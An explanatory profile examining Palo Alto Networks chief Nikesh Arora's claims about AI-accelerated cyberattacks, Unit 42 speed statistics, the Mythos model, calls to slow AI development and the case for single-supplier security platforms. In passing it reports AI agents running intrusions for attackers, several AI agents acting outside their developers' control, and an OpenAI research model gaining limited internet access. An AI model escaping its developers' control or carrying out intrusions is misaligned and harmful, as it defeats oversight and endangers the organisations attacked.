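# Nikesh Arora on AI, AI agents and the future of cybersecurity

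## Who Nikesh Arora is and what his company sells

Nikesh Arora is the chairman and chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company in Santa Clara, California. It sells equipment, software and services that organisations use to keep intruders out of their computer systems and deal with those who get in. Since early 2023 he has talked regularly about how artificial intelligence affects that business. He argues that AI makes attackers faster, and that companies should therefore buy their defences as one integrated platform from one supplier instead of collecting separate products from many. He also says that AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software, data and accounts, need identities and limited permissions, much as employees do.

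Arora joined Google a few months after its stock market listing in 2004 and rose to chief business officer under Eric Schmidt, according to Garfinkle's *Why Sam Altman takes his hardest questions to Nikesh Arora* (2026). He left to become president of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and has run Palo Alto Networks since 2018. The company's market value was around $18 billion when he arrived and $127 billion in November 2024, according to Albergotti's interview for the news site Semafor, *Silicon Valley veteran Nikesh Arora on tech’s role in government* (2024). By December 2026 it was $373 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI* (2026). Arora comments on the AI laboratories as someone who has advised Altman, the head of OpenAI, for years.

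### What the company sells

The Israeli entrepreneur Nir Zuk cofounded Palo Alto Networks in 2005 as a firewall maker, according to Garfinkle's *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense* (2026). A firewall inspects the traffic between a network and the outside world and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Arora told analysts on the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that network security of this kind is still its largest business. Customers can buy the firewall as a physical box, as software, or as a subscription service that employees connect through wherever they work.

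Cloud security protects the programs a customer runs on computers rented from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Its tools look for mistakes in the code and settings, and for attacks on the running programs.

XSIAM is the company's main product for the security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. It gathers records of activity from laptops, networks and cloud services and uses machine learning to pick out the few that a person should look at. Arora said on Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that in the company's own centre, this cut billions of events to just over 100 alerts and a handful of incidents.

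Identity security controls who or what can log in to a system and what they can do there. The company entered that field by buying CyberArk. It completed the purchase in February 2026, according to a filing listed by Boardroom Alpha, a site that tracks company filings. It now sells CyberArk's products under the name Idira. A newer product, Prisma AIRS, protects the AI systems that customers build or use.

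The company's fiscal year ends on 31 July, so its "fiscal 2024" began in August 2023 and the call on that year's second quarter took place in February 2024. Arora told analysts in May 2023 that no customer's budget year ends on 31 July. The date only means that his sales staff have to close as many deals as they can before it.

For the year to 31 July 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported more than 70,000 customers and revenue of $11.48 billion, of which $9.2 billion came from subscriptions and support. When Arora talks about growth, he most often cites next-generation security annual recurring revenue, or NGS ARR. This is the yearly value of all contracts active on the last day of the period, excluding hardware, professional services, and the older subscriptions and support contracts attached to firewalls. NGS ARR was $9.10 billion at the end of that year.

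Many of Arora's statements about attackers rest on the work of Unit 42, the company's threat research and incident response team. Its researchers publish reports on hacking groups, and its responders investigate breaches at other organisations. In December 2026 Arora told a conference audience that the company had caught one hacker attacking 19 companies at once with an open-source AI model. Unit 42's own report, as Lichtenberg summarises it, is slightly more cautious in its wording. It describes attacks on at least 19 organisations over two weeks, which the team believes were the work of one person or a handful of people.

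Unit 42 also brings in customers. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Arora described a retailer that first hired the team for incident response, along with a product trial and a small installation, and later signed a contract worth several million dollars. That November the company offered its largest customers a standing arrangement for Unit 42's help at no charge. Within about 90 days, 400 of the 1,500 customers that received the offer had signed up.

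### Analysts, customers and conference audiences

Arora makes most of his detailed statements on earnings calls. Every quarter he reads prepared remarks to bank analysts, who then question him. The analysts' job is to value the shares, so he talks about the size of markets, the growth of products and the value of recent deals. He also discusses threats, as reasons for customers to spend. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2024 Earnings Call* (2023), he listed several, including more frequent ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment) and larger ransoms. He then said that the pace of attacks and the attention of company boards were "fueling a strong demand environment".

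Customers hear about the same attacks as something that could happen to them. In Garfinkle's profile, Arora says his conversations with them changed after Mythos, an Anthropic AI model known since April 2026 for its skill at finding software flaws. Before Mythos, he says, a company he called about security might as well have told him to go and stand by the insurance salesman. Now chief executives want to see the model and talk about it.

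Arora uses everyday examples with a general audience. He asked Albergotti how anyone could know that a driverless taxi would not lock its doors and drive its passenger to Sacramento. He explained AI agents by describing a single agent that would book the flight, the car and a table for dinner for a trip to New York.

Arora's tone can change a lot between settings. In September 2026 he told analysts that in an AI-driven threat environment "there is no longer anywhere to hide". In December, at a conference session called "The Dark Side of AI", he said people "shouldn't be scared at all" about AI-powered hacking, though he granted that there were more attacks than ever. The statements don't strictly conflict, because in September he was talking about old flaws in company systems that AI can now find within minutes, and in December about how badly things are likely to turn out.

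### Generative AI on the calls of 2023

Arora first discussed ChatGPT with analysts in February 2023, in what he called a "detour towards AI". He said he had tried it on the way to India to give a convocation speech, and had rewritten the speech to call it the best thing that had happened to security. Customers had not been asking about AI three months earlier, but now they all wanted to know whether it was in their security products.

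He built on this by arguing that a chatbot can be useful or amusing with imperfect data, but a product that blocks attacks needs clean, comprehensive data in real time and has to sit in the path of the traffic to stop anything. Palo Alto Networks' products already sat in that position and collected such data from tens of thousands of customers, so he concluded that the company was the best placed to use AI for security. In his prepared remarks that day, he treated AI as a tool for defenders.

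By May Arora planned to use generative AI to improve the detection of attacks, let customers operate the products in ordinary language, and make the company's own staff more efficient. Palo Alto Networks also planned to deploy its own large language model for security within the coming year. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks CEO Arora* reports that he told CNBC the company had used generative AI to write marketing narratives in four hours instead of two weeks. The prepared remarks mentioned attackers briefly, and at the end of an answer to an analyst he added "something you didn't ask but I'll say": his product team was studying how adversaries might use generative AI to write new malware.

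On Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), held in August, Arora distinguished "Precision AI" from generative AI, as he has done ever since. He uses "Precision AI" for models that decide whether something is an attack. He said these have to be right every time, because a mistake lets the intruder in, so the company trains them itself on data it has collected first-hand. Generative AI is for summarising data and talking to the user. He expected real security gains from generative AI too, since some breaches happen because customers misconfigure a complicated product. He also said there was "a dark side to AI", and left the detail to Lee Klarich, the chief product officer, who named two chatbots associated with crime, FraudGPT and WormGPT, and predicted that AI would be attackers' next major tool.

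In November 2023, Arora said for the first time that there was "some evidence" that adversaries were beginning to use generative AI to make attacks more sophisticated. He gave no example, and then said that most attacks Unit 42 was seeing came through flaws in widely used software, such as the file-transfer program MOVEit. So his talk of attackers using AI was mostly a forecast, at least in 2023. He also gave different figures for the number of AI models at work in the products, over 1,000 in May and "north of 100" in August, though he may have been counting different things.

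### The estimate of February 2024

Arora put a price on all this on Palo Alto Networks' *Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). He said AI would create three new markets in cybersecurity:

| Market | What customers would pay to protect | Estimate for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' use of AI | Staff who might leak data into AI tools or fall for AI-written phishing (fraudulent messages) | $3–5 billion |
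| AI workloads in the cloud | AI programs that companies run on rented computers | $5–6 billion |
| AI network traffic | Exchanges between applications and AI models | $5–6 billion |
| Total | | $13–17 billion |

In the first two cases and the last, he said "over the next five years", which the published transcript corrects to 2030. The spoken version could mean a five-year total, while the corrected one reads as the size of the market in a single year.

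Each estimate starts from something the company already had. It secured more than 100 million users, each a possible buyer of an extra AI security subscription. (If those users were the whole market, $3–5 billion would come to $30–50 each.) It also had more than half a million firewalls installed, which could inspect the AI traffic. Arora said the company had "internally put pen to paper" to reach the figures but did not explain the method. He cited no outside estimate of the three markets, only a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI software would reach $300 billion by 2027.

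A lowered forecast may have influenced the presentation. Six months earlier the company had forecast billings, the amounts it invoices, of $10.9–11.0 billion for the fiscal year. It now expected $10.1–10.2 billion, partly because of a new strategy of giving customers free months if they moved onto its platform. Arora needed to give investors a reason to look past the next year, and he used the AI markets to support a new target of $15 billion in NGS ARR by 2030.

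It is too early to say whether the estimate was right. The clearest indication so far is Prisma AIRS, which passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by July 2026, within four quarters of its general release. Arora called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history, but $100 million is less than 1% of the low end of his estimate. The true figure for 2026 must be higher, because other suppliers also sell in these markets and some of the company's own AI-related sales come from other products, but his remarks don't give enough information to work out how much higher.

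### His commercial interest

Fear of AI attacks raises demand for what Arora sells, as he acknowledges. In December 2026 he joked that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, keep proving AI to be "so dangerous from a cyber perspective that business is great for us". Lichtenberg presents the remark alongside the company's latest results, which show that revenue grew 39% and NGS ARR grew 66% in the quarter to 31 October 2026.

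Those growth rates overstate the effect of fear, because much of the growth came from acquisitions. The year-earlier quarter included no revenue from CyberArk or from Chronosphere, a maker of monitoring software that the company acquired in the same period. In the quarter to April 2026, Palo Alto Networks' revenue rose 31% to $3.0 billion, including $388 million from the two acquisitions. Without them it would have risen about 14%. That quarter ended too soon to show much effect from Mythos, so the later increase in demand may well be real, but its size can't be determined from the headline figures. Alarm also doesn't automatically lead to sales. Revenue growth slowed from 26% in the quarter to January 2023 to 19% in the quarter to January 2024, while Arora was starting to warn about attackers' use of AI.

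Arora's company profits from attacks, but that does not make his claims false. It also sees a great many attacks, through Unit 42's investigations and the products installed at its customers, and few outsiders have comparable data. Because of his commercial interest, though, Arora is likely to choose striking cases to repeat. Unit 42's cases are already skewed towards serious incidents, since organisations call in outside responders when something has gone badly wrong.

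Agreement from other security companies is weaker evidence for Arora's claims than it seems, because they have a similar commercial interest. To support Arora's remark that attacks are at a record, Lichtenberg cites a count of 2,803 attacks per organisation per week in September 2026, up 48% in a year. The count comes from Check Point, which also sells firewalls. Arora's more optimistic statements may serve his interest too. At the same conference he said, "I think the defenders are winning", and his company benefits if customers believe the products they pay for are working.

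Arora's commercial interest matters most when he moves from describing the threat to recommending a remedy. Government agencies and academic researchers, who have no platform to sell, can check whether attackers use AI and whether it makes them faster. Even if they confirm both, that wouldn't show that a company is safer buying its security from one supplier. When Arora argues that it is, he is recommending his own firm, often with figures that only his firm can produce.

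## The claim that AI makes attacks faster

Arora argues that AI shortens every stage of an attack and that defences run by people can't keep up. He concludes that companies should move money from keeping intruders out to systems that detect them and repair the damage automatically.

Arora developed this argument over about two years. On Palo Alto Networks' November 2023 call, he told analysts that attackers were doing damage much faster than before. He cited a Unit 42 case in which they took 2.4 terabytes of data in 4 hours (he said 14, but the transcript corrects it). On the company's *Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), held in May, he said intruders needed only hours to get in, find valuable data and take it, while their victims took days or weeks to notice and stop them. At that point he was still only predicting that AI would make attacks even faster.

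In *Palo Alto Networks's Nikesh Arora*, a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Arora said AI was already making attacks faster. When a flaw in a widely used program is announced, an attacker can ask a freely available model without safeguards how to exploit it. If two attempts fail, the attacker can describe how the target responded and get a third suggestion. People who would once have needed an expert can keep going on their own, so breaches take less time.

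Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, which covers more than 750 cases that Unit 42 handled in 2025, describes other stages of an attack. Attackers start scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. They probe hundreds of targets in parallel, tailor phishing messages to the recipient's job, and use models to write scripts and ransom demands. One extortionist, who had stolen data but had no plan for collecting money, used a language model to write a script with deadlines and pressure tactics. The extortionist then recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk and reading the script off a screen.

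Arora told Sequoia's interviewers that security had traditionally been about 95% prevention and 5% detection and repair. Prevention fails against flaws nobody has seen before, so a company has to collect records from all its systems and look for unusual behaviour, which only machines can do in real time. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus* quotes his advice at a summit in December 2025: "Don't spend all your money in protection." His reason was that defenders have to be right every time, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

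That is true of the break-in itself. Once inside, an intruder has to avoid notice at every step, while the defender only has to detect one. So the imbalance does favour spending more on detection, as long as the defender detects the intruder before the theft is finished.

### What the speed figures measure

The attack times that Arora and his company quote measure different things. Most run from the break-in to exfiltration, when the attacker copies data out of the victim's systems.

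| Figure | What it measures | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Break-in to exfiltration, Unit 42's cases in 2025 | Median |
| 72 minutes | The same, down from 285 minutes in 2024 | Fastest quarter of cases |
| 25 minutes | A ransomware attack that Unit 42 staged | Laboratory test |
| 39 seconds | Break-in to exfiltration, with no case or year given | Unexplained, perhaps one fastest case |

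The median time attackers take to steal data is the best guide to a typical attack, and it has hardly changed in recent years. Unit 42's average fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2023, according to Palo Alto Networks' *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* (2025), and the median for 2025 was still two days. The comparison is rough, because the company uses the abbreviation MTTE for a mean in some documents and a median in others. But two days is also plausible as a median for 2023, because attackers took data in less than a day in about 45% of that year's cases, according to Palo Alto Networks' *2024 Incident Response Report* (2025).

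The fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration within 72 minutes in 2025, down from 285 minutes in 2024. The company bases its claim that attacks are four times faster on this drop, but fewer cases changed than that ratio suggests. In 2024, 19% of intrusions took less than an hour, so between 19% and 25% took less than 72 minutes. That share was 25% in 2025, an increase of at most six percentage points.

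Palo Alto Networks' announcement, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes the 72 minutes to "the fastest cases" but leaves out the median. The trade site Cybersecurity Dive then reported that attacks were moving four times faster "on average", but Unit 42 did not find that.

The 25-minute figure comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (May 2025). Unit 42's researchers simulated a ransomware attack from first compromise to exfiltration, using AI at every stage, and the company called the result a 100-fold increase in speed. The baseline appears to be the two days that real attackers took on average in 2024, since two days is about 115 times 25 minutes. That compares a test with real intrusions, in which attackers may wait for days for reasons unrelated to their tools.

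By September 2025 the company wrote that some attacks complete their objectives in as little as 25 minutes, without mentioning that the figure came from a simulation. It also compared the 25 minutes with nine days in 2021, which would be a 518-fold increase in speed, but still called the increase 100 times. In February 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Becomes an Afterthought* (2026), an article based on a conversation with Arora, again gave 25 minutes as the time of actual ransomware attacks, in the company's words rather than Arora's. On Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held in June, Arora correctly described the 25-minute attack as a simulation, but dated it to "earlier this year" when it was more than a year old.

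The 39-second figure has even less support. Palo Alto Networks' *39 Seconds* (2026) attributes it to "Unit 42 research" without naming a case, a year or an amount of data, and the incident report's passage on exfiltration times doesn't include it. A script that already had a valid password could copy a small file in 39 seconds, so the figure may be true of some incident, but it doesn't show how long attacks generally take. The same post describes the fourfold gain as a "400-times" increase, probably a slip for 400%.

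Two competitors also publish yearly reports, but these can't confirm or refute Unit 42's fourfold gain because they measure different intervals. CrowdStrike measures how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, measures how long intruders stay before anyone detects them, which depends on the defender as much as on the attacker.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

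Much of the acceleration came too early for AI to explain. The average time to exfiltration had already fallen to two days by 2023, when Arora still saw only "some evidence" of attackers using generative AI. The company's post on ransomware speed gives two other causes: brokers who sell access to networks they have already broken into, and criminals who rent out ready-made ransomware. Companies have also moved more of their data into online applications, where an intruder with a stolen login can copy it quickly. Data from these applications was relevant to 6% of Unit 42's cases in 2022 and 23% in 2025.

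The evidence that attackers used AI in 2025 is mostly indirect. Unit 42 found attack scripts with unusually thorough comments, and its negotiators received ransom messages that were unusually consistent in tone and timing. Both suggest that attackers used a language model. But Unit 42 acknowledges that it can't observe much of this activity because it takes place on attackers' own machines, and the team has published no comparison of attack times with and without AI.

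A case from 2026 is stronger evidence. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which one person used AI agents to get through a company's layers of defence. The agents did in less than 10 hours what Unit 42 estimates would normally take people about two weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). Sam Rubin of Unit 42 gave the news site CyberScoop a slightly lower estimate of at least 10 days. The agents were about eight times faster if two weeks means 80 working hours, and more than 30 times faster if it means two weeks around the clock.

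The human time is an estimate, and Unit 42 learned from the attacker, during ransom negotiations, which kind of AI was used. Ten hours is also much longer than 72 minutes. Attack times depend heavily on the target, and some of the fastest thefts may not involve AI.

The agents in that case used more than 50 known techniques, none of them especially new. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, likewise says that attackers generally are applying AI to methods they already use. He argues that if AI makes attackers faster, organisations that rely mainly on detection and response may struggle, so they should put more emphasis on prevention. This is nearly the opposite of Arora's advice. His colleague Richard Emerson agrees that the methods are old, but his remedy is closer to Arora's. He expects AI agents eventually to outpace human defenders,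 who will need AI of their own to respond in real time.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency with no security products to sell, reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

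Arora is therefore right that AI makes attacks faster, though nobody has measured how much faster across many cases. His spending advice has weaker support. Preventable gaps helped the attacker in more than 90% of the incidents that Unit 42 handled in 2025, which suggests that basic prevention is still worthwhile. However, some of those gaps were failures to see what was happening, which better detection would fix. And if a typical attacker takes two days and a typical company takes days to notice, companies already need quicker detection, regardless of AI or laboratory times.

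### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Arora had his team use an unreleased version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Palo Alto Networks' internal systems. Garfinkle reports that it found them at a speed and scale that troubled him, though she gives no count. He also saw "the best marketing moment for the cybersecurity industry in history". In June he told analysts that, with early access to the leading laboratories' most advanced models, the company had done a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, so the company was doing familiar work at about 17 times the usual pace.

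The models also reported flaws that weren't there. Arora put the error rate at up to 25% and warned that a company letting AI make repairs without supervision might "patch something that was working perfectly fine". An attacker who tries a false lead loses a few minutes, but a defender who acts on one can take down a production network. A model with that error rate is therefore more useful for attack than for unsupervised defence.

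Arora said on Palo Alto Networks' June call that there would be "a three to six-month window" before such systems became more capable hackers around the world. That put the change between September and early December. Lichtenberg reports that in December Arora said Mythos's abilities were now "commonplace in every model that's out there". Whoever attacked the 19 organisations in Unit 42's report used the open-source framework Cairn with Chinese models, and the British agency also found criminals using cheap open models. These findings don't show that those models match Mythos, but they do show that useful attack tools had reached ordinary criminals within about the time he gave, even though the US government had restricted access to Mythos.

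In June Arora also said that models like Mythos could run a whole attack campaign from start to finish. Attackers were generally not yet using them that way. Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that fully automated attacks were not far off, "but right now it's piece by piece by piece".

### Patching and the outages of November 2026

Defenders use the same models to look for flaws, which someone then has to fix. In November 2026 Arora told analysts that software makers and researchers were disclosing critical flaws at nearly seven times the previous year's monthly average, according to Alspach's *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (2026). He expected large numbers of patches for at least another 18 months. Altman told Garfinkle that it would be hard "to patch every bug on the internet".

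Arora recommends virtual patching, which his company sells. A security product inspects traffic on its way to the system and blocks attempts to exploit a particular flaw while the customer prepares the real fix. Until the fix is in place, an attacker can still exploit the flaw by reaching the system through a route the product doesn't inspect. Because virtual patching is a form of prevention, Arora's advice in 2026 was less one-sided than his 2025 call to move money into detection and repair.

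On the same November call he said that many of the major disruptions of the previous weeks were "partially due to unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes". He didn't say which ones. Between 11 and 17 November, outages had hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration had grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

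An official has confirmed Arora's explanation for one outage. It is plausible for others, since a hurried change to a working system often breaks something, but the public evidence doesn't show that it accounts for "many" outages.

### Whether defenders are winning

Arora based his December statement that defenders are winning on attackers' motives. He said hackers usually want a trophy, want money, or want to shut something down for a government, and that in "two out of those three cases, things go back to normal." The exception is a state that wants to cause chaos, because it is really out to get its victim.

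This reasoning is based on the number of motives, when it should be based on the number of attacks and the harm they do. Unit 42's extortion cases from 2025 show that victims often don't fully recover from an attack for money. About 41% could restore their systems from backups without paying, but attackers had damaged the backups in 26% of cases and stolen data in 57%. Among victims who paid, the median payment rose from $267,500 to $500,000 in a year. When attackers promised something in return, such as deleting the stolen data, they kept their word 68% of the time. Victims can't really verify a deletion, so a company may be running again within weeks while criminals still hold its customers' records.

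Arora's list also omits espionage. Palo Alto Networks' incident report describes a group that spent a year inside the systems of technology and outsourcing companies without causing visible disruption, hiding its communications in ordinary encrypted web traffic.

Arora could still be right. If companies are blocking a larger share of attacks as the number grows, defenders are doing better even in a record year. To show that, he would need figures over time on the share of attempts that succeed and the damage they do, and he offered neither.

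### Whether AI development should slow

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Constantin's *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’* (2026). Models could now find dangerous flaws almost instantly, and several AI agents had recently acted outside their developers' control. Supporters of a coordinated slowdown argued that safety measures needed time to catch up.

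Arora first answered on X that the call was a "NINJA MOVE". He told CNBC on 22 September that he thought the AI companies wanted sympathy from regulators and a free pass on liability. He called a slowdown "unrealistic", because "not everybody is going to pace themselves". He argued that since some developers would jump ahead, nobody should try to stop the leading laboratories, which he considers the most responsible. He doubted that the United States and China would agree on AI safety soon. He said each company should hold back any product it doesn't trust to be safe.

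He had explained this pessimism in the Sequoia Capital interview. If a powerful model needs a $500 billion computing cluster, governments can find the cluster and keep some oversight of it. If $20 million is enough, the laboratory could be anywhere, and "all bets are off".

CNBC also asked Arora about an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Arora called the real probability "extremely small" and said it was "our job" to build in the guardrails and security. His low estimate seems to depend on companies building those safeguards in time. Amodei wants to slow down because he doubts they will do so at the current pace.

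Two laboratories did slow down that autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause had already begun when Arora spoke to CNBC. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time, until its filters against misuse improved.

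Arora had predicted that not everybody would slow down, and pauses at two companies don't refute that. OpenAI paused in response to an incident and resumed after 11 days. Anthropic's delay may have a tiny effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's decision counts against Arora's account of the laboratories' motives, because a company that only wanted sympathy from regulators would have little reason to delay its own products. Anthropic is also pausing releases until its filters improve, which is what Arora told companies to do with products they don't yet trust.

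## The case for buying security from one platform

Arora's second claim is that a company should replace most of its separate security products with one supplier's integrated set, which he calls platformization. Security buyers traditionally preferred "best of breed", picking the best firewall, the best laptop protection and so on, whoever made them. A product that does one such job is called a point product.

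Arora also distinguishes platformization from bundling, the sale of several products at one price, which may otherwise have nothing in common. Products on a platform share data and settings, so staff can write a rule about employees' web access once and apply it in the office, at home and in the cloud. The pricing still looks much like bundling, though. On Palo Alto Networks' call of 20 February 2024, an analyst compared the strategy to Microsoft's packaging of security with its other software, and Arora later called that "the best analogy".

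### Why Arora thinks one platform is better

Arora starts from the complaint that customers spend more and more on security but are still breached. He said in February 2024 that most customers were spending more on cybersecurity than on IT. That can't be literally true of most companies, since security is normally a small part of IT spending, so he probably meant that it was growing faster. He has also said that security budgets rise by double digits every year while breaches also rise, which is more plausible. But this doesn't show that point products are at fault, because attacks have increased too and there might have been even more breaches without the spending.

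He then blames the gaps between products. "The cost of fragmentation is friction. Friction causes latency," he said on Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Suppose an attacker steals a password by email, logs in from a new country and copies a customer database. The email filter, the login system and the database monitor each record one slightly odd event. If these tools come from three suppliers, an analyst may have to open three screens and match the times by hand. A system that holds all three records can connect them in seconds.

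Arora thinks AI makes this more important because a model can only use the data it is given. He told analysts on Palo Alto Networks' June 2026 call that once everyone has access to frontier models, the advantage shifts to whoever has the best data. His company had more than 125 million sensors in customers' networks, devices and cloud systems, which sent it more than 17 petabytes of data a day.

This is a good argument for putting the data in one place but a weaker one for buying everything from one supplier, because a central store can also take in records from other companies' products. XSIAM, the company's product for security operations centres, does this. In February 2024 Arora said it now supported some rivals' laptop protection because customers had asked for that. One supplier's products may still work together better, but customers can test how much better.

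Arora also expects security to consolidate as other business software has. He wants Palo Alto Networks to become the Salesforce, ServiceNow or Workday of its field. On the company's *Q4 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), he recalled that businesses used to manage customer relations with four or five applications, but after they bought one that did all of those jobs, "you never went back".

Security, unlike sales records, has opponents who keep changing their methods, so new kinds of product keep appearing. Arora acknowledged on Palo Alto Networks' September 2026 call that his company can get "caught flat-footed" when the market shifts. When that happens, it looks at the 40 or 50 start-ups in a category and buys one that got the technology right. A customer who wants the newest defence may have to buy a point product or wait for the platform's owner to acquire its maker.

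### The call of 20 February 2024

Arora had promoted platforms for about five years, but in February 2024 he changed how the company sold them. He told analysts that customers were showing "spending fatigue". When one analyst asked how that fitted with his claim of strong demand, he said customers still wanted security but also wanted more for their money.

Many customers also found it hard to switch. Their existing contracts ended at different times, so a customer that replaced several products at once would pay two suppliers for the same job and risk breaking something. Arora's solution was to sign customers early, start installing the platform, and charge for it only as the old contracts ran out. He estimated that this gave them about six months of free use. In return, they had to commit for three to five years.

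In an example with invented prices, a company pays three suppliers $1 million a year each. The platform would replace all three products for $2.7 million a year, or $900,000 per product, and the company signs a three-year deal on 1 January.

| Old product | Contract ends after | Still owed to old supplier | Free use of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 3 months | $250,000 | $225,000 |
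| Remote access | 6 months | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| Monitoring | 9 months | $750,000 | $675,000 |
| Total | | $1.5 million | $1.35 million |

The offer cuts the company's first-year bill from $4.2 million to $2.85 million, slightly less than the $3 million it would have spent by changing nothing. Palo Alto Networks gives up a sixth of the three-year price and then collects the full $2.7 million a year. Arora disliked the word "discounting" because his recurring revenue at the end is the same as it would be without the offer. But all three products now come up for renewal together, so to leave, the customer has to replace everything at once or find a rival who will make it a similar offer.

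The company also gave customers of its remote-access service a secure web browser free until their next renewal, and it gave 250 free hours of help to each of the 400 customers that had accepted Unit 42's standing offer.

Arora was open about the commercial reasons. He said that when the company sold one product against another, it got "whittled down on price", but when it offered to replace everything, it won more often and kept its price. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether the free periods would start a price war. Arora replied that price-cutting is worst when a customer runs out of time and the old supplier fights for a renewal, so signing early avoids it. That benefits suppliers, but a customer might prefer the discount an old supplier would offer to win the renewal.

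The company had already lowered its billings forecast to $10.7–10.8 billion in November, and now it cut another $600 million. Arora said the cut did not reflect weaker demand. But his chief financial officer, Dipak Golechha, attributed it partly to a shortfall in sales to the US government, which is weaker demand from one group of customers. Golechha also cited the platform offers and more customers paying annually instead of upfront.

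Golechha expected 12 to 18 months of pressure on growth, and Arora promised that growth would accelerate afterwards. The shares fell 28%, their worst drop since the company went public in 2012, according to the technology news site The Stack. Six months later, Arora told analysts he wished he had started sooner.

### Whether platform customers are safer

On a call in February 2024, Arora said that customers on two of the company's three platforms (network, cloud and security operations) had more than five times the lifetime value of customers on one, and that customers on all three had more than 40 times. Later in the call he said that deals covering two platforms were over 20 times as large as deals covering one. He didn't explain why this multiple was higher than the earlier five, but he may have switched from lifetime value to deal size.

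Both sets of figures measure what customers pay, not how safe they are. They also don't show that the platform makes customers spend more, because much of the gap could come from customer size. A bank with 100,000 employees spends more on security than a firm with 500 and is also more likely to need all three platforms.

The company's figures on response times are more relevant. In August 2024 Arora said that more than half of XSIAM customers had cut their median time to resolve an incident from days to under 10 minutes. By September 2026 he was describing a mean of under 10 minutes for customers who standardise on the product. This is a much stronger claim than the same figure for a median, because one week-long incident adds about 10 minutes to the mean of a thousand incidents.

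Some of the improvement is probably real, since software that closes routine alerts saves hours of waiting for a person to do it. But timing usually starts when a product detects something, so these figures leave out the intrusions it misses. They also describe only one product, XSIAM, which a customer could use with firewalls from another vendor.

*Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, a January 2025 study by IBM's Institute for Business Value and Palo Alto Networks, surveyed 1,000 executives in 18 countries. Their organisations used an average of 83 security products from 29 suppliers. Organisations that had moved to platforms took 72 fewer days to detect an incident and 84 fewer days to contain it.

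Both sponsors had an interest in that result. IBM had agreed in 2024 to sell part of its monitoring business to Palo Alto Networks, and Arora said the two companies would work together to bring XSIAM to IBM's customers. The survey's design is also weak because it compares different companies at one moment, and those that manage to consolidate may simply be richer or better run. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after they switched and compare their breaches and losses.

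The cost argument is easier to believe. Palo Alto Networks' website claimed that platforms had helped customers go from more than 40 security tools to fewer than 10, according to The Stack. Whatever the exact numbers, a company with fewer products has fewer contracts to manage and fewer systems to train people on. That could be worth paying for even if the company's security stayed the same.

### Lock-in and dependence on one supplier

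Rivals questioned whether the platform was really integrated. In March 2024 George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which protects laptops and servers, dismissed hardware makers' platforms as single-purpose products stitched together. He wasn't objecting to platforms in general, since CrowdStrike sells one too. His criticism has some basis, because Palo Alto Networks built its platforms partly through more than 20 small acquisitions. A buyer can test the integration by asking to see one rule work across all the products.

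Lock-in is a more serious problem. In February 2024, Arora said that a competitive advantage in security products lasts two to three years. He was explaining why his company should hurry, but he was also asking customers to commit for three to five years. By his estimate, a customer could spend the second half of a contract with products that are no longer the best.

Arora points to how few customers leave. In June 2026 he said that platform customers had single-digit churn and net retention of 120%, which means that a group of customers who paid $100 a year earlier were now paying $120, even though some had left. Those figures could reflect satisfaction or the difficulty of switching.

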